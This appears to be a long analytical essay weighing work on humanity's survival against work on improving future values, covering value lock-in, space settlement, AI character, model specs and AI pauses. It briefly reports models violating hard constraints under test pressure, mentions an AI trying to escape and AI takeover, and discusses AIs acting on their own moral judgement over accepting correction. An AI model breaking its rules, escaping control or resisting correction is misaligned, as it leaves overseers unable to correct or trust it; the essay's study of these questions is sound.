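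Subjects' values could become as permanent as their rulers'. If most new minds are AIs, whoever designs them can choose their values, so a dictator could do without secret police by creating a population that sincerely supports him. Even in a democracy, parents and companies might give every new mind the moral views of the day. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop in a society that chooses its successors' values. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and others might remove their doubts under social pressure.

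However, a person who lives forever could still change their mind. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that immortal people might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than mortals could. This is more plausible for ordinary people who argue with their equals than for a dictator surrounded by copies of himself.

Hutchinson doubts that rulers could make their power permanent, because new technology has repeatedly destabilized those in power and advanced AI would bring new technology unusually quickly. MacAskill replies that discoveries must eventually run out, and that rulers with superintelligent advisers would make fewer mistakes in the meantime. But a ruler would have to survive the fastest technological change in history before discoveries ran out, and would be most likely to lose power during that period, while trying to make it permanent.

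### Star systems that are easier to defend than to attack

Even without a world government, the first division of space could be permanent. It is hard to hit a target from light years away, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy everything the attackers came for. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that if a weak group could defend its star system against a much stronger group, whoever reached a system first could keep it indefinitely.

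The rules for the first division would then matter for billions of years. If the rule were "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would control almost everything, while the richest groups would if governments auctioned the stars. Settlement could begin soon after advanced AI arrives. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in our galaxy and every other galaxy within reach. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base.

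Hutchinson expected people to send probes early and later overtake them with better ones. This would work only if the early probes were slow enough. Suppose a ship leaves for a star 1,000 light years away at half the speed of light. It takes 2,000 years, so a ship that leaves 500 years later at 90% of the speed of light arrives almost four centuries before it. But if the first ship travels at 99% of the speed of light, it takes about 1,010 years, and even a rival travelling at the speed of light would have to leave within ten years to catch it. People with later technology could therefore overturn a slow settlement, but would have little chance of overturning a very fast one. Hutchinson accepted that a sudden acceleration in technology would make a difference.

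A more basic doubt is whether defenders would keep their advantage. Castles and trenches protected people until someone invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill acknowledges that defensive advantages have always been temporary, and the mechanism works only if this one lasts until there are no more weapons to invent. Nobody knows which side the final weapons will favour. Even if defenders could hold their territory permanently, they could still change their minds about what to do with it, unless they had also designed their successors or written a constitution for an AI to enforce.

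### How an early change could shape a later lock-in

A value change made today can affect the next billion years if it lasts long enough to influence a permanent decision. In the Tremlett symposium, MacAskill compared this to billiards, where one ball moves the next. He expects most of the long-term effect of present changes to come about this way, for example through ideas about digital rights that affect a later, permanent law.

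Suppose that a new norm about digital minds has a 50% chance of lasting 30 years, and that governments write a permanent constitution at the end of that period. If the norm has a 10% chance of changing the constitution if it survives until then, it has a 5% chance of a permanent effect. The norm's supporters need to predict a few decades of politics, which is hard but much easier than predicting a million years.

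Power could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its rule for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people might already be able to reach it. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces.

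The government would have to survive 27 such stages to last a billion years. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 6% chance of surviving them all. With a 99% chance at each stage, it would have a 76% chance. Even a government that seems secure at every stage is therefore far from certain to rule permanently, but a 6% chance of determining the next billion years would still have an enormous effect on expected value.

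### Is lock-in more likely than extinction?

MacAskill told the Tremlett symposium that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, especially if extinction means that intelligent life from Earth ends for good. He said lock-in could happen through institutions that AI enforces or because star systems are easy to defend. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, but he said he hadn't thought about it much and that the answer might depend on what counts as lock-in.

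Whether lock-in is more likely than extinction depends just as much on what counts as extinction. Under MacAskill's definition, the chance of extinction is below 1%, so lock-in needs only a small probability to be more likely. In a May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, he estimated a more than 50% chance that some event by 2100 would meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. That category is much broader than lock-in and would include an AI takeover.

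Even if lock-in is likely, work on values is justified only if people know which changes would improve the future. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that events could narrow the range of possible futures without making the future better or worse on average. For instance, immortality would certainly shape the future, but it is unclear whether it would improve it.

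MacAskill agrees that an effect has to be predictable as well as permanent, and says his figure of more than 50% would be lower if it covered only predictable effects. Some effects are easier to judge than others. For example, it is hard to say whether immortality is good, but much easier to say that a sadistic dictator shouldn't be the first to have it.

### What someone who doubts all this should work on

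A thorough sceptic thinks that only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, and that the effects of even world wars and global dictatorships eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* that this view supports maximising the chance that the civilisation humans began survives in some form. It doesn't support Maxipok, which is broader, because many existential catastrophes would leave a civilisation behind.

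That rule gives no priority to AI alignment. If AIs replaced us, the civilisation that humans began would still survive, because humans built the AIs. The sceptic should worry instead about events that would leave neither humans nor AIs, such as an engineered pandemic before AIs can maintain themselves. The sceptic might even want self-sufficient AI sooner, because it would survive such a pandemic. The billions of deaths in an AI takeover would still be a reason to prevent it, but that reason doesn't depend on the far future.

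Prioritising alignment for the sake of the far future requires predicting that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one for a very long time. Most people probably believe this, but MacAskill sees no strong reason for anyone to trust that prediction who declines to judge whether the future would be better under American or Chinese dominance. Both judgements are about how well civilisation would be run by whoever gains control of it this century. One objection is that all human futures resemble each other far more than they resemble an AI's. MacAskill replies that human futures could themselves differ dramatically in value.

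A sceptic might also say that a takeover is no different from extinction, because the AIs wouldn't be conscious and so their civilisation might be worth nothing. But the sceptic must then make a confident prediction about what lasts, namely that those AIs would never create conscious minds, even over billions of years.

The most natural reason to expect an AI takeover to be permanent is that AIs don't age, can copy themselves exactly, and could prevent anyone from challenging them. People with aligned AI could use the same abilities to make their values permanent, so anyone who expects a takeover to last for this reason already accepts most of the argument that values can last.

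## Can deliberate effort change values for the better?

Someone has to bring about better values, however long those values would last. MacAskill and Trammell write in Forethought's supplement that if the case for Flourishing fails, it probably fails at this step.

### What one more person achieves

They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Tractability here means how much of a problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve.

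Suppose 1,000 people work on Surviving and 20 on Flourishing. Doubling the first group would remove 10% of the risk of catastrophe, doubling the second would remove only 0.2% of the shortfall in *F*, and each further doubling would have the same effect. Flourishing is then 50 times more neglected and 50 times less tractable. One more recruit to either group would remove about 0.014% of the risk or shortfall it works on, because the recruit adds 5% to the small group but only 0.1% to the large one. Neglectedness and tractability therefore cancel out, and the remaining difference is scale. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the recruit would do about 35 times as much good on Flourishing.

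MacAskill and Trammell put the difference in scale higher, at about 100. The table combines that figure with their other two guesses, then repeats the calculation with two lower figures, 12 and 1.9. The 12 comes from averaging the gains across their three pairs of estimates for *S* and *F*, and 1.9 is the lowest ratio they consider reasonable. The three middle columns show the good the next dollar does if spent on Flourishing, as a multiple of the good it does if spent on Surviving.

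| Scale ratio | 10 times more neglected, 100 times less tractable | Neglectedness and tractability cancel | 100 times more neglected, 10 times less tractable | Tractability penalty at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 12 | 120 | 120 to 1,200 |
| 1.9 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 19 | 19 to 190 |

With a scale ratio of 100, Flourishing ranks first throughout their range of tractability penalties (10 to 100), because it would have to be at least 1,000 times less tractable than Surviving for the ranking to flip. With a ratio of 1.9, a penalty of 19 is enough to flip the ranking if Flourishing is only 10 times more neglected. That is well within their range, so someone who expects survivors to do fairly well can't tell from these numbers which problem to work on.

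Taken literally, MacAskill and Trammell's central figures make the next dollar about 100 times more useful on Flourishing. Yet they conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". They don't explain the gap, but there are good reasons for caution. They are least sure of the tractability figure, and any error in it changes the final estimate proportionally. The factors may also be linked, since a field can be small because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. MacAskill and Trammell admit that it is often hard to contribute to this work at present, and they advise many people to build up skills or savings first. The ratio applies only to money spent well, so it is a poor guide if there are few good ways to spend it.

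The estimates also cover more than values, because flourishing includes institutional questions such as the rules for settling space. MacAskill and Trammell give no separate figures for value change, which could be harder than the rest.

### Why it might be harder, and how much harder

Some work to prevent extinction can be done without anyone else's agreement. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for lamps that sterilise the air, and a company can invest in alignment research. But rights for digital minds would need laws, perhaps international ones, so campaigners would first have to persuade many people, including some who would lose by agreeing. The owners of AI systems, for instance, might oppose welfare rights for those systems even if the rights were justified.

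MacAskill and Trammell counter that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times its present resources, for the same progress. They think problems harder than that usually have an obvious defect, such as being physically impossible to solve or having no plan for solving them.

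On the same assumptions, a problem 100 times less tractable than an ordinary one would need a thousandfold increase in resources for 1% progress. But if *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, removing 1% of the shortfall in *F* would do as much good as removing 36% of the risk of catastrophe, so a field can rank higher even if almost all the work in it fails.

The history of AI safety is one of the two considerations that most influence MacAskill and Trammell. A decade ago, they were sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, and there were hardly any places to work on it outside the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Since then, researchers have identified more promising projects, people have started new organisations, and there are now dozens of places to work or donate. MacAskill and Trammell expect that work on values and institutions could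 develop in the same way.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the growth of AI safety as a field had actually made anyone safer. The question matters because that growth shows that early research can create jobs that look useful, but not that it reduces the danger. AI safety is also only one example, and people are more likely to forget speculative fields that never led to useful work.

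### Latent demand

Neglectedness can change quickly if the public becomes aware of a danger. MacAskill's figure of more than $1 trillion for removing a 0.1 percentage point risk is easy to reproduce. In a country of about 340 million people, that risk amounts to 340,000 expected deaths, or $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. Tremlett objected to the $10 million figure, pointing out that the American government would spend far more per life to free hostages, and probably far less on some cheap ways of saving people.

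Even if the trillion is far too high, the public's greater interest in staying alive makes preventing extinction easier by creating a broad coalition, but it also makes value change more neglected by comparison, as OscarD noted in the same symposium. MacAskill thinks neglectedness matters more.

Latent demand for work on preventing extinction is a reason to expect that work to become crowded, and also a reason to campaign now to turn the demand into spending. Which reason is stronger depends on timing. If governments increased spending on AI safety tenfold, the next private dollar might do a tenth as much good there, and the case for working on changing values instead would be stronger. Until then, a campaign that costs $1 million and persuades a government to spend $1 billion could be one of the best uses of money available.

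Some value changes also have latent demand. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge, for example, that many people badly want to avoid authoritarian rule. David Moss, who took part in the symposium, suggested that promoting democracy might be more popular than reducing risks from AI, though his early research did not support this.

### Past moral campaigns

Manheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that there is very little evidence about how to steer the long-term future, apart from avoiding extinction. Nick Laing replied with a list of movements that had deliberately improved the world, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas, free HIV treatment and campaigns against caging hens. Laing thought most of them had needed protest and community organising. Manheim agreed that organising had helped, but observed that several of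 the changes happened without it.

A list of successful campaigns can't show how often campaigns succeed. Tobias Baumann, who researches ways of reducing suffering, is fairly optimistic about changing values, but he concedes that most of the positions people campaigned for in the past have become irrelevant. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, he also asks whether campaigners brought about the most impressive success, the end of slavery, or whether industrialisation made slaves obsolete and public morality changed as a result.

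If machines would have ended slavery anyway, the abolitionist campaign could still have spared whole generations, but it would be no more a precedent for longtermists than a slightly earlier ban on battery cages. It is hard to know what would have happened without the campaign, because industrialising countries traded with each other and copied each other's laws, so we can't cleanly compare countries that had abolitionists with countries that didn't.

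Baumann thinks values and technology probably influence each other. People who care about animals help to develop slaughter-free meat, and once it is cheap, it becomes easier for everyone else to care about animals. If he is right, campaigners could improve values most by speeding up a technology that makes better values convenient.

Mo Putera, another commenter on Manheim's post, cited some evidence about tactics from James Özden, who founded the Social Change Lab to study protest movements. Özden's review of the research concluded that a nonviolent radical wing probably helps a movement, because it can win support for more moderate groups and draw attention to an issue without reducing support for the movement's goals. Putera trusted this general conclusion, but advised great caution about claims that protest movements are more cost-effective than the best charities. Support and attention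 also fall far short of what a longtermist needs, which is for people to apply the new values decades later to beings that don't yet exist.

Campaigners may not need to persuade a majority of the public. Farmers in many places must stun animals before slaughter, although most people show little concern for farm animals. Baumann argues that modest concern can secure the cheapest improvements, which may prevent a large share of the suffering. He adds that the concern has to be consistent. Many people who love dogs do nothing for pigs, and they might neglect a faceless sentient program in the same way.

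### The character of AI systems

A few companies decide how the leading AI systems behave, and persuading them could be much quicker than persuading the public. In *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) write that they believe working out what character AI systems should have, and getting companies to build it, is among the most valuable work anyone can do today. They use "character" to mean how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic an AI is, and in what circumstances.

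In one of Forethought's examples, two rival countries each assume that the other's AI will be a tool of domination, and one threatens to attack data centres. In a second version, both countries' AIs follow a constitution that the two governments negotiated and can verify. Each government knows what the other's AI will refuse to do, so the weaker one no longer fears that its rival will depose it. MacAskill and Davidson claim that the choice between ethical and obedient AI matters a great deal, but not that ethical AI is the better choice.

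The main counterargument is that companies have little choice. Competition pushes them towards whatever customers will pay for, and people will still control how they use the systems. MacAskill and Davidson answer that these constraints leave companies some choice, and that some changes have large benefits and only small drawbacks. For example, a company would lose very few customers if its AI refused to help plan a coup. They also argue that early choices may influence later ones, and that giving AI a good character could smooth the transition to more powerful systems.

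Companies now write down the character they want their models to have. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. *BMMS* (2026) tested how well models follow such documents, including their hard constraints, which are rules a model should never break. These are the results for the Model Spec's hard constraints when the researchers put the models under pressure.

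| Model | Maker | Share of the Model Spec's hard constraints violated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 31.7% |
| Two Claude models | Anthropic | 22.0% and 23.2% |

OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's rules more often than Anthropic's models did, partly because the version of GPT-4o tested was sixteen months older than the document containing those rules. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the document, closed only about half of the gap between GPT-4o and the Claude models.

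These figures suggest that a company's training methods can matter more than the text of its rules, but they don't show that the text has no effect. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the rules and one without, and compare how they behave in situations that weren't in their training. A model can also follow a rule during a test for reasons that have little to do with what it values.

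The documents also have faults. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) traced differences in how models behave to problems in their specifications, using a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had extracted from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. If two principles conflict and the document doesn't say which comes first, the model's behavior will depend on something else in its training. The paper also describes earlier work that asked 1,002 people what principles an AI should follow. Different groups prioritized conflicting values, so a company that consulted the public would still have to choose between them.

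None of this shows how long a good character would last. A company can rewrite its document and retrain its model within months. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects most of the impact in the near term, for example on how concentrated power becomes and how people begin to think about big decisions. He also thinks today's designs could set precedents for superintelligence, in which case writing a constitution would be like "writing instructions to god", a phrase he borrowed.

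A commenter on *AI character is a big deal* thought this emphasis was backwards. They argued that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should expect nearly all the value to depend on what happens after it arrives, so near-term effects matter mainly because they change how the transition goes. That seems right for a longtermist. If so, the most important way today's documents can affect the far future is by setting precedents, which is also the way with the least evidence behind it.

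Tyler John made a bolder case for using AI to shape values in the comments on Manheim's post. Powerful agents with stable, well-understood goals, he argued, would let their makers predictably determine what happens in the reachable universe, as would an AI built to enforce a constitution forever. Manheim replied that this was an argument for alignment research, and that giving enormous power to agents with simple goals was almost certain to end badly. John suggested scaling up emulations of human brains, or building AI whose reasoning engineers can verify. With either approach, anyone who wants to shape the future this way still has to solve alignment first and then choose the right goals.

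### Ignorance, backlash and time

Manheim's broader objection is that there is no single way to control the value of the future. Biosecurity has fairly clear points of leverage, such as preventing the release of an engineered virus, but moral and technological change is so complex that most attempts to steer it could do good in some plausible futures and harm in others. For example, giving digital minds the vote could protect them or let them outvote everyone else.

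Baumann thinks advocates can do without detailed predictions. If more people care about suffering, some of them will be in a position to help when an important decision comes, whatever the decision turns out to be. They might even shape advanced AI before public values have time to drift back. His argument depends on three assumptions:

- Advocacy increases the number of people who hold the values. It could instead provoke opposition, as the Westboro Baptist Church's campaign against gay people may have done.
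- People with better values act better. Baumann's own counterexample is that many animal rights advocates want to preserve wilderness, where he thinks animals suffer greatly.
- Human values will have some influence over the future. They won't if an uncontrolled AI takes over.

All three assumptions have to hold. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together about a 34% chance, which would be a small discount by longtermist standards. But the first two are more worrying than the discount suggests, because if either fails, advocacy can do harm rather than just have no effect.

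Baumann expects little backlash against concern for all sentient beings, since people who disagree with it rarely fight for its opposite. This may hold only while the cause is small and people have to give up little for it. *Effective altruism in a non-ideal world* warns that people often overestimate how far their views will prevail in open debate, and that effective altruists trained in moral philosophy may be especially prone to do so. It recommends appealing to the values people already have, even when those values seem mistaken.

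There may also be too little time to change values. Greg Colbourn, who thinks a misaligned superintelligence will probably kill everyone soon, told the symposium that work on the trajectory of the future was unlikely to produce results before then. MacAskill and Trammell call this one of the strongest arguments against tractability. AI safety took many years to become a field, and they think the newer areas look comparatively better if AI that matches humans at most tasks is at least three years away.

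The objection is much stronger against some projects than others. A campaign to change how a whole population sees animals might need 30 years, while a company could amend its AI's constitution this month. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that five years is too long should cut the expected value of a five-year project by 90%. If the project would otherwise have been 100 times better than the alternative, it is still better after that cut.

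A reader of the Forethought newsletter proposed reducing existential risk before turning to values. MacAskill agreed that urgency matters, but only if other people will take up the postponed work later, and he thought people generally overstate the argument for postponing. He suggested working now on early versions of the problems instead. For example, governments will soon decide who owns resources mined from asteroids, and their rule could set a precedent for other star systems.

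### Is spreading values a contest?

Anyone with unusual moral views has a simple argument for spreading them. Suppose 500 million people are seriously competing to shape the future, 5,000 of them share your view, and each person gets an equal share of the future's resources. If you see little value in what the others would do, the expected value of the future is roughly the chance of survival multiplied by your side's share. Raising either one by 1% raises the expected value by 1%, and you need only 50 converts to raise your side's share by that much. Brian Tomasik made a similar argument in 2013. He guessed that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase support for a neglected view by 1% to 10%.

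The EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* defines moral advocacy as promoting values that one considers beneficial. The people it converts would otherwise have supported something else, and the groups that lose them can hire advocates too. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) found it far-fetched that such efforts could change values in the long term, but his main point was that the change would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. In Baumann's account of the argument, the contest is often zero-sum. One group spreads its values, another responds by spreading opposing ones, and both spend money without changing anything.

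Suppose two groups each expect to control half of the future if civilisation survives, and each sees no value in the other's half. Civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving. Each group can spend its budget on safety, which raises that chance by two percentage points, or on advocacy, which wins 5% of the future from its rival. Each group assigns a value of 100 to a future that is guaranteed to happen and entirely under its control.

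| | The other group works on safety | The other group spreads its values |
|---|---|---|
| Your group works on safety | 42 | 36.9 |
| Your group spreads its values | 45.1 | 40 |

Whatever the other group does, you gain by choosing advocacy. The other group faces the same choice, so both choose advocacy and end up with 40, although they would have had 42 if both had worked on safety. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

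Baumann has several replies. The groups will meet again many times, which gives them a reason to cooperate. In ordinary politics everyone promotes their own values and then compromises in parliament, and this works tolerably well. Most importantly, altruistic values are rarely exact opposites, since nobody wants to make total welfare as low as possible.

The last reply is correct, but it helps the case for advocacy less than it seems to. Suppose each group in the example thinks the other's half of the future would be 80% as good as its own. If both work on safety, each gets 75.6, but a group that switches to advocacy gets only 74.6. As values become more alike, the contest does less damage, but winning it also gains a group less, so safety becomes the better choice even for a selfish group.

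Advocacy does best when it creates something that doesn't require others to give up much. Anthis, defending moral circle expansion against the same charge, said he had never heard anyone object that they liked their moral circle small, but he expected more resistance to including insects or simple computer programs. Advocates would face little opposition if a small change in how people design software would prevent immense suffering, but they would certainly face it if concern for digital minds meant giving those minds half the galaxy.

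In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, Tyler John described trajectory changes as "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". He called this cynical and oversimplified but said it was roughly his own view, though he did not mean it as a reason to stop pursuing such changes. Powerful people compete fiercely for power today, but very few compete for power over the distant future, because most people care much less about it. He therefore provisionally favoured changes that would not shift any power until later.

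This is a persuasive account of neglectedness, but it strengthens Christiano's objection. The plan works because the people who would lose aren't paying attention, and many of them haven't been born. If they noticed, they would have good reason to resist, and to distrust whoever tried it.

Christiano also had a practical reason for preferring causes that most people support. *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes him saying he was glad not to be trying to "distort the values of the future at their expense". He thought altruists could achieve much of what they hope for only if the rest of the world was broadly on their side. Preventing an AI takeover easily meets this condition, since nearly everyone would benefit, but choosing an AI's values may not.

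Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, proposed that rivals who might otherwise fight for complete control should agree to divide the benefits, and that people should strengthen institutions that make such agreements possible, including democracy and global governance. He came to find the case for compromise more persuasive than he had expected, and he withdrew his earlier argument insofar as it encouraged people to act at each other's expense. He still welcomed persuasion that used arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about.

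### Promoting reflection instead of a doctrine

According to Baumann, advocacy partly gives people arguments that help them reach the view they would hold after careful thought, and partly just pushes them towards the advocate's view. He thinks only the second effect raises the problem of cooperation.

Longtermists could put most of their effort into the first part. They could fund public debates about digital minds in which opponents of legal rights get equal time and money. They could press AI companies to build systems that present the best arguments against a user's opinion when asked and don't steer everyone towards the company's own morality. Governments could make the first laws about space temporary, so that people who change their minds can still change the law. Each measure would be useful to groups that disagree about almost everything else, and would give them time to arrange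 the trades that Forethought considers the most likely route to a very good future.

Reflection isn't perfectly neutral, because someone has to decide who takes part, what information they receive and when they stop. In the discussion of Anthis's essay, one commenter said that any process of reflection that failed to produce a wide moral circle was seriously flawed. Another replied that guaranteeing that result would override some people's considered values. An advocate who accepts only one outcome has gone back to promoting a doctrine. A process is fair only if its designers would still support it if they expected their own views to lose.

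That is a real drawback for people who are confident that they are right. Someone convinced that digital minds can suffer would have to accept the chance that a well-informed public decides otherwise, with terrible results. The drawback grows as permanent decisions approach. If a government is about to write rules that AI will enforce forever, and the debate is unfinished, the advocate may do best to campaign for delay, which people on most sides can support without first agreeing on what is right.

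## Would the two rankings lead to different work?

Someone can accept that better values matter enormously and still think that longtermists should secure survival first, because people can improve their values later if civilisation survives but not if it goes extinct.

### Survive first, reflect later

The argument relies on option value, the benefit of putting off a decision that you can't reverse. *Option value an introductory guide* notes that effective altruists have often used the idea to support reducing existential risk. Many of them hope that humanity, if it survives, will begin a "long reflection", a period of moral inquiry before it makes irreversible choices such as how to settle space. In a discussion with Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, the alignment researcher Mark Xu said he wanted to leave every confusing philosophical question to the long reflection and meanwhile build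 AIs that help keep humanity's options open.

Suppose that settling space is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that staying at home is worth 0. If people settle space whatever happens, survival is worth 0 on average. If they can first find out which future they would get, and stay at home when it is the bad one, survival is worth 50 on average. But if they would stay at home in only one bad case out of ten, that average falls to 5.

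*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the last case is the realistic one. People in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the motive to change course, because a society with both would rarely have become so terrible. The post quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who points out that careful, modest altruists would already have avoided most bad futures. Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants will know more than we do.

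Improving a civilisation's values is less drastic than ending its expansion, so survivors might manage it more often. But a contented society might see no reason to change its values, even if it had the power to.

Wei Dai doubts that reflection would go well even if people tried it. People disagree about which arguments are good, and he thinks most lack the ability or philosophical training to improve their values through reflection. He also thinks people often adopt moral views to gain status and don't like to admit it. He would want a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy correctly that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

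Humanity may also not get a pause between securing its survival and choosing its values. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects the years before superintelligence to shape its values, the institutions around it and who controls it. If he is right, the same few years could determine both whether humanity keeps control and which values guide the future. A longtermist who waited until humanity was safe before working on values might then find that other people had already made the important decisions.

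Option value is a good reason to avoid extinction and an equally good reason to avoid a permanent constitution written in a hurry, so it also supports work on values whenever that work postpones irreversible choices.

### Pause AI now or later?

Postponing the AI transition would give people more time to work on both aims. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum in 2026, Dai and Davidson argued about when to pause. Dai was surprised that MacAskill, who expects so little from the future by default, wanted to pause when AI reached human level instead of immediately. Few people currently work on improving the future, so Dai thought each month of AI progress used up opportunities that nobody was ready to take. During a pause, philosophers could study how to make AI better at moral reasoning, and campaigners could persuade AI companies to consider building systems that are uncertain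 about morality and want to do good.

Davidson replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with such problems. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thought pausing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He was tentative about all this, and he accepted that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely.

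Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since the first might create the mechanisms and the precedent for a second. Davidson had been thinking that the world could do only a limited amount of pausing, though he agreed that an early pause might make later ones more likely. It might also make them less likely if people saw nothing concrete come of it.

If a later pause would be ten times as valuable as one now, as Davidson suggests, the choice depends heavily on whether the world can pause more than once. If a pause now would use up the only chance, waiting is better as long as the later pause has more than a 10% chance of happening. If both pauses are possible, the early one is worth having unless it makes the later one less likely by more than ten percentage points.

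The researcher Katja Grace sides with Dai. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, she argues that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes dangerous. She also argues that the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that a first pause would show people that institutions can control it. One commenter thought the main obstacle was that few people expected AI to become dangerous soon, rather than a sense of impossibility. He agreed that governments urgently need a way to verify a pause, which would be useful even before they used it. Another commenter on her piece said that doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people believe it was effective and fair the first time.

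Waiting could also make a pause politically harder. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* points out that human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would fight to continue. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up the research the pause was meant to stop, perhaps for someone working alone in a garage. But mass unemployment caused by AI might turn voters decisively in favour of a pause.

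Dai and Davidson also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dai worries that AI will be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics or coding, because developers have little reliable feedback to train it on. It might even set philosophy back by making bad arguments persuasive. Davidson thought AI had been fairly good at these skills so far, and expected it to speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Dai has come to find that plausible too. But without experiments, it is also harder to notice when a fast answer is wrong, so Davidson's factor of ten depends on AI being good at something that is unusually hard to test.

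### Work that serves both aims

Hutchinson's two examples of work that reduces many AI risks at once are a pause and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. An employee who can safely speak out might reveal that a model has tried to escape, or that an executive is secretly training it to obey him alone.

The table sorts the main kinds of work. "Survival" includes preventing an AI takeover.

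| Work | Leans towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing AI | Both | Gives alignment researchers and moral debate more time |
| Whistleblower protection | Both | Exposes dangerous systems and attempts to seize power |
| Better collective decision-making | Both | Helps people notice dangers and moral mistakes |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | Survival | Works whatever values the AI's owners have |
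| Defence against engineered pandemics | Survival | Prevents deaths, with unclear effects on values |
| Legal status for digital minds | Values | Changes how well they live if civilisation survives |
| Moral circle advocacy | Values | Extends concern to beings who might otherwise have no protection |
| Technical alignment | Disputed | Prevents takeover, but may serve any owner |
| Choice of alignment target | Mostly values | Decides what an aligned AI would aim for |

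These leanings aren't fixed. A pandemic that killed a billion people could destroy liberal democracies, or it could frighten governments into lasting cooperation. Work against dictatorship might also prevent an AI takeover. Bella, a commenter on Hutchinson's essay, suggested that a ruler who relied on AI to stay in power might give it more and more control, making it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

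Work that serves both aims can also take different forms. Someone worried mainly about takeover would want a pause to last until researchers could align AI. Someone worried mainly about values might want it to continue until the public had also debated the status of digital minds.

### Where alignment belongs

Under the debate week's definition of extinction, most technical alignment work counts as improving the future, because AIs would still exist after a takeover. Yet alignment looks like the clearest case of survival work, since it is meant to stop AI from killing or displacing us. The table uses the definition of Surviving rather than the debate week's.

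MacAskill remarked that AI safety is about who guides the future, which led Lucas Tucker, a newcomer to the discussion, to ask whether it was more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular technology. The answer depends on which danger is larger. It hardly matters who runs the company that builds a superintelligence if nobody can make it do what they want, but once somebody can, that person's values matter a great deal. Dai complains that people worried about AI have settled on aligning it with human intentions and rarely ask what would happen if they succeeded.

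Davidson accepts that work on AI character would be pointless if alignment were hopeless, but he thinks there is a good chance that it isn't. Even if today's alignment methods fail on superintelligence, developers could use new methods to aim for a character that people had already agreed on.

The target also affects survival. An AI that always accepts correction may be less likely to take over than one that acts on its own moral judgement, but it is also more useful to a tyrant. Davidson calls this a real trade-off and wants more research on getting the main benefits of both. Alignment could also conflict with values. A reader in the *Better Futures* thread asked whether some methods might be bad for digital minds, which could happen if a method that kept AIs under control also made them suffer.

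### When survival and values conflict

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government, "Strong World Government", that forces a choice between removing a 1% risk of extinction and avoiding a permanent 5% loss in the future's value.

The table counts the freer future as worth 100 if nobody destroys it, and shows how easily other assumptions change the answer.

| Assumptions | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
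|---|---|---|
| The original case | 99 | 95 |
| The risk is 6% | 94 | 95 |
| The risk is 6%, with a 60% chance that another species would replace us and do as well | 97.6 | 95 |
| The risk is 1%, with only a 10% chance that the authoritarian controls are permanent | 99 | 99.5 |

In the last row, the government is worth accepting because a temporary loss of freedom matters very little on the scale of the far future. With a 1% risk of extinction, refusing would be better only if the chance that the loss is permanent exceeded 20%. Someone who counts only people alive today would have a strong reason to accept even in the original case, since a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths.

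Few real policies match the original case. Governments usually have milder options, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, and they can repeal most laws. Nobody can measure a 5% loss in the value of all future centuries. But weaker versions of the conflict are common. Critics of an AI pause fear that enforcing it would require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. One defender replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control.

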